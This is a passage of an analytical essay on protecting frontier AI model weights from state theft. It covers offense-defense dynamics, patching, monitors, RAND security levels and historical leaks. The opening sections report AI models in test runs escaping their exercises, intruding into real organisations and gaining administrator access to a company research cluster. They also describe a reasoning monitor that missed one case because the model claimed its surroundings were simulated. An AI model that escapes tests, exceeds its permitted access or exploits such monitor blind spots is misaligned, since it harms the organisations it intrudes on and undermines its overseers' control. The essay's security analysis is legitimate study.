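| Hugging Face (OpenAI's models) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Yes, by 13 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | At least two did not |
| Fourth incident (Anthropic's model) | January | August or soon after | No report that it did |

Anthropic wrote in its post that two of the three organisations listed had not detected the activity, and that it was still trying to reach the third. Later in the post, it wrote that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, and made no exception for the third. The safe reading is that two certainly missed the intrusion and nothing suggests that the third noticed.

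One reason for the difference may be the amount of activity. At Hugging Face, many agents worked together and shared what they learned. Each of Anthropic's runs used one copy of a model for 10 to 34 hours. Four or five cases are too few to establish a detection rate, but they suggest that companies tend to notice the AI intruders that generate the most activity.

The figure of one run in 23,500 matters because a laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will see even events this rare. It should not be read as a success rate, since the models were trying to solve an exercise and most never looked for a real company.

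For the security of weights, the most worrying part of OpenAI's case may be that on 19 July its models gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. An AI agent that a company runs is in some ways like an employee, because it starts inside the outer defences. Anthropic says its own tests ran on separate machines with no access to sensitive internal systems, so a model that gained the same kind of access there would have been further from reaching those systems.

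### First the attacker, then the defender

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. This is a reason to expect AI's effect to change over time. One of their main examples was the search for software flaws. If both sides search very little, the attacker rarely finds anything. If both search somewhat harder, the attacker often finds a flaw the defender has missed. If both search extremely thoroughly, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

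In this invented example, a system has ten flaws and each side has the same chance *f* of finding any one of them. If the two sides search independently and the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the probability that the attacker finds a given flaw and can still use it is *f*(1 − *f*). The attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *f*))^10. The last column assumes that the defender fixes only 90 per cent of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them.

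| Chance each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has a working flaw, all fixed in time | Attacker has a working flaw, 90% fixed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 65% |

Better searching eventually protects the defender in the middle column but mostly fails to in the last, where the attacker's chance peaks at about 96 per cent and then never drops below 65 per cent, however well both sides search. Once both sides can find nearly every flaw, the outcome depends on how fast the defender fixes them.

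Evidence from 2026 shows both attackers and defenders searching much harder for software flaws. One group in Anthropic's threat report had AI agents looking for flaws around the clock, and a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Among defenders, Mozilla reported that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anthropic says the model found zero-days in every major browser.

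Mozilla had early access to Mythos. Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that brought large technology companies and others together to secure critical software with the model, is meant to give defenders that kind of head start. In the example above, if the defender finds 90 per cent of the flaws while the attacker still finds only 10 per cent, the attacker's chance falls from 61 per cent to about 10 per cent. But a head start is temporary. According to Associated Press, more than 100 security specialists told the American government in June that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

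### Patching is the slow part

Eric Rescorla, who in the 2000s doubted the value of routine patching, revisits the question in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (draft, 26 July 2026). He argues that attackers and defenders now have similar tools and are likely to find the same flaws. Software maintainers already complain of getting the same AI-assisted report from several researchers.

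His earlier argument made an exception for flaws that attackers were likely to rediscover, and AI may have made such flaws the norm. In Anderson's example, Brian's huge effort was mostly wasted because he rarely found the bug that Paddy would use. If both use similar AI models, Brian is much more likely to find that bug, and the fix is worth having if he installs it before Paddy attacks.

Rescorla thinks that will often not happen, because attackers can use a flaw before defenders have distributed the patch. Verizon's patching figures support him. The median time to fix a flaw completely was 43 days even in 2025, before most of these models existed, and finding more flaws adds to the backlog of patches.

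Patching in a hurry has its own risks. In November 2026 American officials assured a House committee that routine maintenance and patching had caused a series of nationwide technology failures (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*). One of the NSA's classified communications networks also went down. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the director of national intelligence linked that outage to the patching of PHP, a program that many websites run on. A company that has seen a patch take down its network will want to take the time to test the next one properly.

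Defenders can also use AI to translate software into safer programming languages, avoiding whole classes of flaw that come from older languages that let a program misuse the computer's memory. Rescorla cites Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, which its developers moved to Rust in under two weeks with one of Anthropic's models. He warns that nobody can easily review so much new AI-written code, so it may contain new flaws. The method looks more promising for the small part of a system that guards the weights, where people could check the result line by line.

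### How well AI monitors work

AI may help defenders most with the alerts that nobody reads. If it let analysts follow up half of all alerts instead of a quarter, the chance of detection at each stage of an attack would double. Raising that chance from 20 to 40 per cent at each of seven independent stages would offset most of a tenfold increase in attempts.

Real measurements are scarce, but Anthropic has tested several AI monitors on its three main incidents after the fact. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents, and those in products such as its coding tool would have blocked two. A fourth type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, also caught two but missed the most serious incident.

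In the case the monitor missed, the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor, also an AI model, relied on that claim and judged that no real harm was occurring. The same bad reasoning therefore defeated both the model's own restraint and the check on it, which is a common-cause failure. A monitor that looked only at network traffic would not have seen the claim. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own incident and now says that controls for prevention, detection and response must be independent of each other.

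These results probably overstate how well the monitors work, because Anthropic knew which incidents it was looking for. Incomplete coverage is a separate problem, which a better monitor would not fix. The first search for incidents missed the January case because it left out the transcripts that contained it.

The live monitors shorten the delay between an alarm and a response. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when a monitor flags an attempt to escape a test, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Schwartau's terms, detection and reaction together take almost no time. This works because the company runs the agent and can stop it at any point. An outside intruder's agent runs on computers the defender doesn't control, so the defender can block only the steps that pass through its own systems.

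### Who is ahead for now

Rescorla concludes that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. His draft also presents the opposing view of Holley of Mozilla, who argues that the number of defects is finite, so defenders using AI will eventually be able to remove them. Rescorla accepts that this may happen one day, and the two disagree mainly about how long attackers will keep the advantage. The pattern they describe is close to the one Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted.

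For most organisations, the evidence from 2026 fits the early part of that pattern, when attackers have the advantage. Even Anthropic decided in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

But both men are writing about software in general, most of which belongs to organisations that patch slowly and can't rewrite much of their code. A leading AI company can search its own critical code with models that nobody outside has yet, and it can keep that code small. The software protecting its weights might reach the later stage, which favours defenders, while its office software remains as exposed as anyone else's.

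AI also helps some attackers more than others. An intelligence service with a thousand experts gains less skill from it than a student who can now do the work of a skilled team, though the service can now run more operations at once and look for flaws in more places. The main change in the threat to weights may be that more governments, and perhaps some criminals, can attempt what only a few states could manage before.

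## How well weights can be protected against a state

More governments can now attempt to steal a frontier model, so it matters more whether a company could stop them. That depends on which state is trying, how hard it tries and how long the defence has to last. No system could hold off every state forever, but holding off one state for two years is a more modest goal. People often misunderstand each other because they haven't said which of the two they mean.

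### A definition with numbers

In a late 2024 LessWrong discussion of the post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, one commenter defined "state-proof" security as security that even a top-priority Chinese effort would probably (80 to 90 per cent) fail to beat within two years. A top-priority effort is one of the state's three most important cyber attacks of the year. The commenter thought this standard roughly matched RAND's SL5, and that a company would need to meet it by the time AI made AI research ten times faster. The commenter did not predict that anyone would meet it, and thought companies were not on track.

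Another commenter, who had worked in formal security, replied that no such security exists. They first took "top priority" to mean as important as the survival of the Chinese state, but still objected once the definition was clearer. They doubted that anyone could protect a file against an operation of that size for two years while people were using it, and thought RAND's measures overlooked many ordinary spying techniques.

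The standard is less demanding than its name suggests, because it allows a 10 to 20 per cent chance of theft every two years. If the risk stays constant, the chance of theft over five years is between 23 and 43 per cent. The definition also covers only one company. If three companies have equally good models, and a state makes a separate top-priority attempt on each, its chance of stealing at least one within two years is between 27 and 49 per cent.

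In the seven-stage example used for the intruder's dilemma, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 25 per cent chance of success if each stage has a 40 per cent chance of detection. Raising detection to 42 per cent would lower the attacker's chance to the 20 per cent that the standard allows. This calculation assumes that no single weakness disables every alarm. If more than about one attempt in 45 met such a weakness, the company would miss the standard even if its monitoring caught every other attempt.

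Nobody could test the standard directly. A company would have to survive 14 full-scale attacks in a row to show, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that an attack had less than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. RAND budgets up to $1 billion for each OC5 operation, so the tests could cost $14 billion, and each would last two years. Anyone who declares a system state-proof is therefore relying mostly on a judgement about its design.

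### At or just below level 3

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches amid AI security warnings*. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3, which is slightly harsher than the wording Reuters relayed.

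Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully" at SL3, according to Faisal. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about the dangers of AI. She said they could do much more and that the government should require it.

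Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, because outsiders can't see most of a company's controls and may rate its security too low, though they may also miss weaknesses and rate it too high. On the day the report appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems. A security review with that access would do a lot to settle the dispute.

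The dispute is also fairly narrow. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on securing AI companies' internal models, likewise puts the leading companies at about SL3. Nobody quoted in these accounts suggests either company has reached SL4, the lowest level meant to stop most ordinary operations by a leading state. Anthropic says in its reports that it hasn't secured its weights against such attackers.

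### What the companies have published

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten "notable security controls" for the weights of its more capable models. Four of them make stolen credentials less useful:

- Staff log in with physical security keys, which fake login pages can't capture.
- Only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights.
- Accounts with special powers in the cloud have to log in again every hour.
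- Sensitive systems refuse requests from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials.

The others are egress limits, a second person's approval for access to weights, a ban on unapproved software on staff devices, limits on where the cloud systems can store weights, network separation, and central monitoring.

This is a sensible list for stopping criminals, who often rely on stolen credentials. It doesn't include checks for tampered hardware or staff vetting, both of which matter more against a state. Anthropic may well have other controls it did not list.

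The February report also describes the attackers these protections are not meant to stop, including state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-like resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last term is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

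The August report kept the same scope. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary on it, Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. It gives three reasons to expect the task to get harder:

- The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies.
- AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature.
- As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or distil its models, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

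The third reason is easy to overlook. Making distillation harder is probably still right, but it sends the most determined users towards the weights.

The first reason is that Anthropic probably depends partly on security it doesn't run. The February report lists services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, alongside Anthropic's own, as ways for customers to reach Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model. Some copies of the weights presumably run on each provider's machines.

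Anthropic intends to complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects before automation doubles the pace of AI progress, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. These projects would look for unconventional ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz found only marginal progress on this and Anthropic's other plans for that stage, and thought the theft of an unreleased model described in the report would be extremely bad. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further than its current protections. They call for weight theft to add little risk even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

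OpenAI has published less detail. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links safeguards to a model's abilities, requires extra security for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability or seems likely to. The rule applies during development, even if OpenAI never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises the principle but criticises the extra measures as vague or missing. It also notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. Hacktron's break-in in September 2026 was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Neither break-in is evidence that anyone could have reached the weights.

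Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale in its Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions recommend roughly level 4 security for a model that could fully automate AI research, and lower levels for most other dangerous abilities. These are targets, and they don't show how well Google protects its weights today.

### What levels 4 and 5 require

A company can reach SL3 largely by doing ordinary corporate security very well. The higher levels require it to change where it keeps the weights, how people use them and whom it has to trust.

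The biggest change is network isolation. For the highest security level, RAND's 2024 report recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, with very few outside connections. An intruder who controlled an employee's laptop would then have no ordinary route to the weights. But researchers constantly move code, data and results between systems, and every exception made for their convenience gives an intruder another possible route.

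People also need a way to use the model without being able to copy it. RAND proposed hardware that would hold the weights and let through only questions and answers, much as existing devices use a cryptographic key without revealing it. This is easier to do for keys, because a key is tiny and the calculations are short. A frontier model runs on many expensive chips at once, and each needs access to some of the weights.

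SL4 also requires hardware to enforce the egress limit. Anthropic enforces its limit through the network, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts as progress towards SL4 but not as meeting it. An intruder who takes over the network's controls may be able to raise that limit, but could not remotely raise a physical one. The essay says that Anthropic's ban on unapproved software already matches an SL4 measure.

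Isolating a network does little to stop an employee who works inside it. Governments address this with background checks that continue after hiring and can draw on records a private employer can't see. An AI company hires worldwide and competes for a small number of researchers, some of whom would refuse intrusive checks or fail them for reasons unrelated to spying. The company can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access, but the people who maintain the machines will still need it.

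A state with a billion dollars could also try to tamper with chips, servers or networking equipment before they reach the data centre. The company can inspect a sample, but it can't take apart tens of thousands of processors, so it needs manufacturers who can show where each component came from and what software it contains. Even a very rich AI company, acting alone, will struggle to get this evidence from every supplier.

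A government could help with much of this. It knows more about foreign spies, can vet people more thoroughly and employs some of the few specialists who could imitate an OC5 attack. It can also put pressure on manufacturers. But working with a government means letting it into the data centre, and a company that worries about its own state seizing the weights may not want that.

Some of these arrangements exist already. According to Anthropic's February report, its models for national security customers run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and every user has a security clearance and works from an approved network. This shows that a developer can offer a capable model inside a heavily protected system. However, the arrangement adds another copy of the weights, and Anthropic does not currently monitor how those customers use the model. Serving a few thousand cleared officials is also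 much easier than serving the public.

### How long it would take

The most cited estimate for reaching SL5 is about five years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives that figure in its automatically generated summary, which also mentions "massive investment". The post recommends a partnership between government and industry. If serious work had begun when RAND published its levels in 2024, it would finish around 2029. The post put most laboratories at SL2 to SL3. The latest ratings put the two leaders at about SL3, so they don't seem to have moved up much.

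A company that starts building SL5 for today's model will be protecting a very different one when it finishes in five years, and some of the attackers will have better AI too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI's abilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. At that rate they would double at least 15 times in five years, though the trend probably won't last that long.

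The SL5 Task Force is trying to shorten the wait for SL5. It brings together security specialists and people from AI companies to design secure machines, networks, buildings, supply chains and staffing, so that a company could adopt SL5 when it needs to without having to invent it first. This work is useful even if no company wants the full set of restrictions yet, because some parts take years to design and manufacture. The designs could still fail in practice if companies rush to implement them.

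AI may speed up the software side of this work, and a company could use it to check designs. It helps less with building a chip factory's inspection system or earning a foreign supplier's trust. Those tasks depend on construction, contracts and people, so they will probably determine how long the work takes.

### What it would cost

A leading AI company could probably afford to spend a few billion dollars on security, though the expense would be large. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion after a funding round in March 2026, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that about 600 of its current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of its shares in a single sale in October 2025.

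Lost speed is harder to accept. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the *Financial Times* report, warns that stronger security could seriously hurt the companies. A researcher on an isolated network can't install a new tool in a minute or take work home. An engineer who needs a second person's approval at midnight has to wake someone up. Thousands of people would face small delays like these every day.

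An invented example shows when strong security is worth the delay it causes. Suppose a company is ahead of a foreign state's laboratories, and a theft would wipe out its lead. Strong security would delay the company's progress by three months over the next year but reduce the chance of theft that year from 60 to 20 per cent.

| Current lead | Average lead kept without strong security | Average lead kept with it |
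|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 9 months | 3.6 months | 4.8 months |

With these numbers, the company gains from strong security only if it is more than six months ahead. The example counts only the race with the foreign state. Including the harm a thief could do with the model would strengthen the case for security. The example also ignores domestic competitors. A company that slows down by three months while a domestic rival carries on may lose customers and staff even if nobody would ever have stolen its model.

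That is a good reason for companies to adopt the restrictions together, or for a government to require them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests starting with models that companies use only internally and that pose more risk than those they sell, and protecting them against OC4 attackers at a minimum. Isolating these models would not interrupt a public service, because they have no outside customers. But it would slow down the research that companies increasingly use them to do.

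The essay also recommends asking employees which restrictions they could tolerate, and offering flexible working and counselling to security staff under pressure. People who find a rule unbearable tend to find a way round it, and they may leave for a company that doesn't have it.

### Secrets that states have kept and lost

Governments have spent decades protecting secrets from each other, often with methods that look a lot like SL5. Their record is mixed.

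| Secret | Known loss | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the atomic bomb, 1940s | Scientists on the project gave it to the Soviet Union | American codebreakers read Soviet messages |
| NSA documents, 2013 | A contractor, Edward Snowden, copied them | Newspapers published some of them |
| NSA hacking tools, 2016 | An unknown source obtained them | A group called the Shadow Brokers published them |
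| CIA hacking tools, 2016 | An employee took them | WikiLeaks published them as "Vault 7" |
| Main signing key of the internet's name system, since 2010 | None known | |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and told most of them very little. Germany and Japan seem to have learned almost nothing useful from it. The Soviet Union, then an ally, had sources among the scientists at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. One of the sources, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, confessed in January 1950.

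The United States still had a four-year monopoly on the bomb, because the Soviet Union knew how to build one but had no plutonium. It had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. A state that steals model weights needs only the right computers, and may already have them. The bomb is a better comparison for stolen algorithmic insights, which take a good deal of work to use.

Snowden worked for the NSA through a contractor and had administrator access. After his disclosures, the agency announced a two-person rule for administrators and said it would cut their number by about 90 per cent. Advice to AI companies now includes both measures. It is discouraging that one of the world's most secretive organisations adopted them only after a major leak.

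They came too late to prevent the next losses. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools, and criminals and states later used some of them in attacks that spread around the world. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools. That same month the FBI arrested another NSA contractor, Harold Martin, who had been taking secret material home for up to 20 years. Investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. Prosecutors never publicly showed that he was the Shadow Brokers' source.

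Martin's case weakens the argument that weights are safe because they are so large. Fifty terabytes is more than enough to hold several frontier models, and an egress limit only restricts what leaves over the network, so it can't stop someone from carrying weights out on a storage device. An AI company therefore also needs to control storage devices and check people as they leave.

The CIA's loss is the case most like a theft of weights. An employee, Joshua Schulte, took a large part of the agency's hacking tools in spring 2016, and the agency didn't discover the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. An internal review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It found that the agency had not properly separated its most sensitive tools or monitored who used them. It also concluded that the CIA might never have noticed the theft if a foreign state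 had received the data and kept quiet.

Outsiders may also have got into sensitive American networks recently. The Jerusalem Post carries a *New York Times* report, also from 4 December 2026, that suspected Chinese hackers used an AI tool called Artex to breach several agencies' networks, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify this either, and China has historically denied such accusations. The account doesn't specify what the hackers took, so it is better evidence that a state can get in than that it can steal a particular secret.

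### Why nobody seems to have stolen the root key

The internet's domain name system translates addresses that people can read into ones that computers use. Since 2010 its operators have protected the top of the system with a signing key. A state that stole the key could gain a powerful way to direct computers to false addresses. No one is known to have stolen it.

The key stays inside special devices that are not connected to any network, at two sites in the United States. Staff use it about four times a year, in a filmed ceremony that outsiders can watch. The device works only if at least three of seven trusted people from around the world take part. The operators can also replace the key, and did so in 2018.

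The root key and the signing key that Storm-0558 stole from Microsoft were both short secrets that a thief could copy in an instant. But the root key's owners made it hard to reach and arranged for almost nobody to need it, whereas Microsoft's key belonged to a huge online service that used such keys all the time.

The root key also differs from the secrets that leaked in that no insider can use it alone. At least three of the four losses in the table involved someone who already had access, and no firewall would have stopped them. An AI company could also require more than one person to unlock the stored copy of its weights, which few people need to access on an ordinary day.

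The developer can't apply the rule to the copies that answer users' questions. A popular model answers questions every second on thousands of machines, and the developer can't hold a ceremony for each one. The machines have to be on, connected and easy to repair. This is the strongest part of the LessWrong objection, which concerned a file in use. Hardware that keeps the weights protected even while the model runs would remove much of the difference, which is why hopes for SL5 depend so heavily on it.

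These cases, like breach statistics, are a poor sample. Snowden and the Shadow Brokers wanted publicity, and the public never hears about most of the secrets that governments keep successfully. The root key has no known loss, but it could have been stolen without detection, although anyone who used a stolen copy would risk leaving evidence.

The record is also less damning than it looks. An agency with a 10 per cent chance of losing a major secret each year will lose one about every ten years, and people will say it can't keep secrets. But it has an 81 per cent chance of getting through any two-year period without a loss, which just about meets the LessWrong definition of state-proof.

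### Whether to expect success

The commenter who called state-proof security impossible predicted that no company, whatever it did, would get 80 per cent protection for two years against a state that tried as hard as if its own survival were at stake. For the smaller effort in the definition, they said only that it would be unreasonable to expect such protection. The government record doesn't support the claim that such protection is impossible, because secrets have often lasted longer than two years under attack.

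Their second argument is better. They had often told clients what a given level of assurance required, only for the clients to refuse, adopt a weak substitute and call it equivalent. They thought real isolation would practically shut an AI company down and let a less careful competitor take the lead, so they would rather prepare for the harm after a theft. Anthropic's controls are some evidence that AI companies will accept inconvenient security, since a ban on unapproved software must frustrate its many programmers. But cutting researchers off from the internet would be a much greater sacrifice, and nobody has yet shown that a leading AI company would accept that.

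Those who think SL5 is attainable point out that most of the parts already exist. Governments run isolated networks, banks keep keys in protected hardware, and the developers have plenty of money. The remaining work is to make the parts work together at the scale of a frontier data centre. This is a convincing reason to expect better security within a few years if companies and governments start now, but a less convincing reason to expect SL5, because the agencies that would help have lost comparable secrets themselves and their help would not remove the insider problem.

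A more modest argument is that a company can do a lot of good by delaying a state, even if it never becomes state-proof. A company at SL4 would stop most of a leading state's standard operations, so the state would have to use one of its few top-priority efforts on the weights and give up something else. If it needed an extra year to succeed, it would get a model that the developer had probably already replaced.

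The argument is strongest while a stolen model is mainly a product that goes out of date. It weakens once a model can do much of the research that produces its successor, because the thief can then use the stolen copy to develop a better one. The LessWrong definition was written for that situation. A state that expected it would also have strong reason to make stealing the weights its top priority, and a developer that had settled for SL4 would have little time left to build stronger security.
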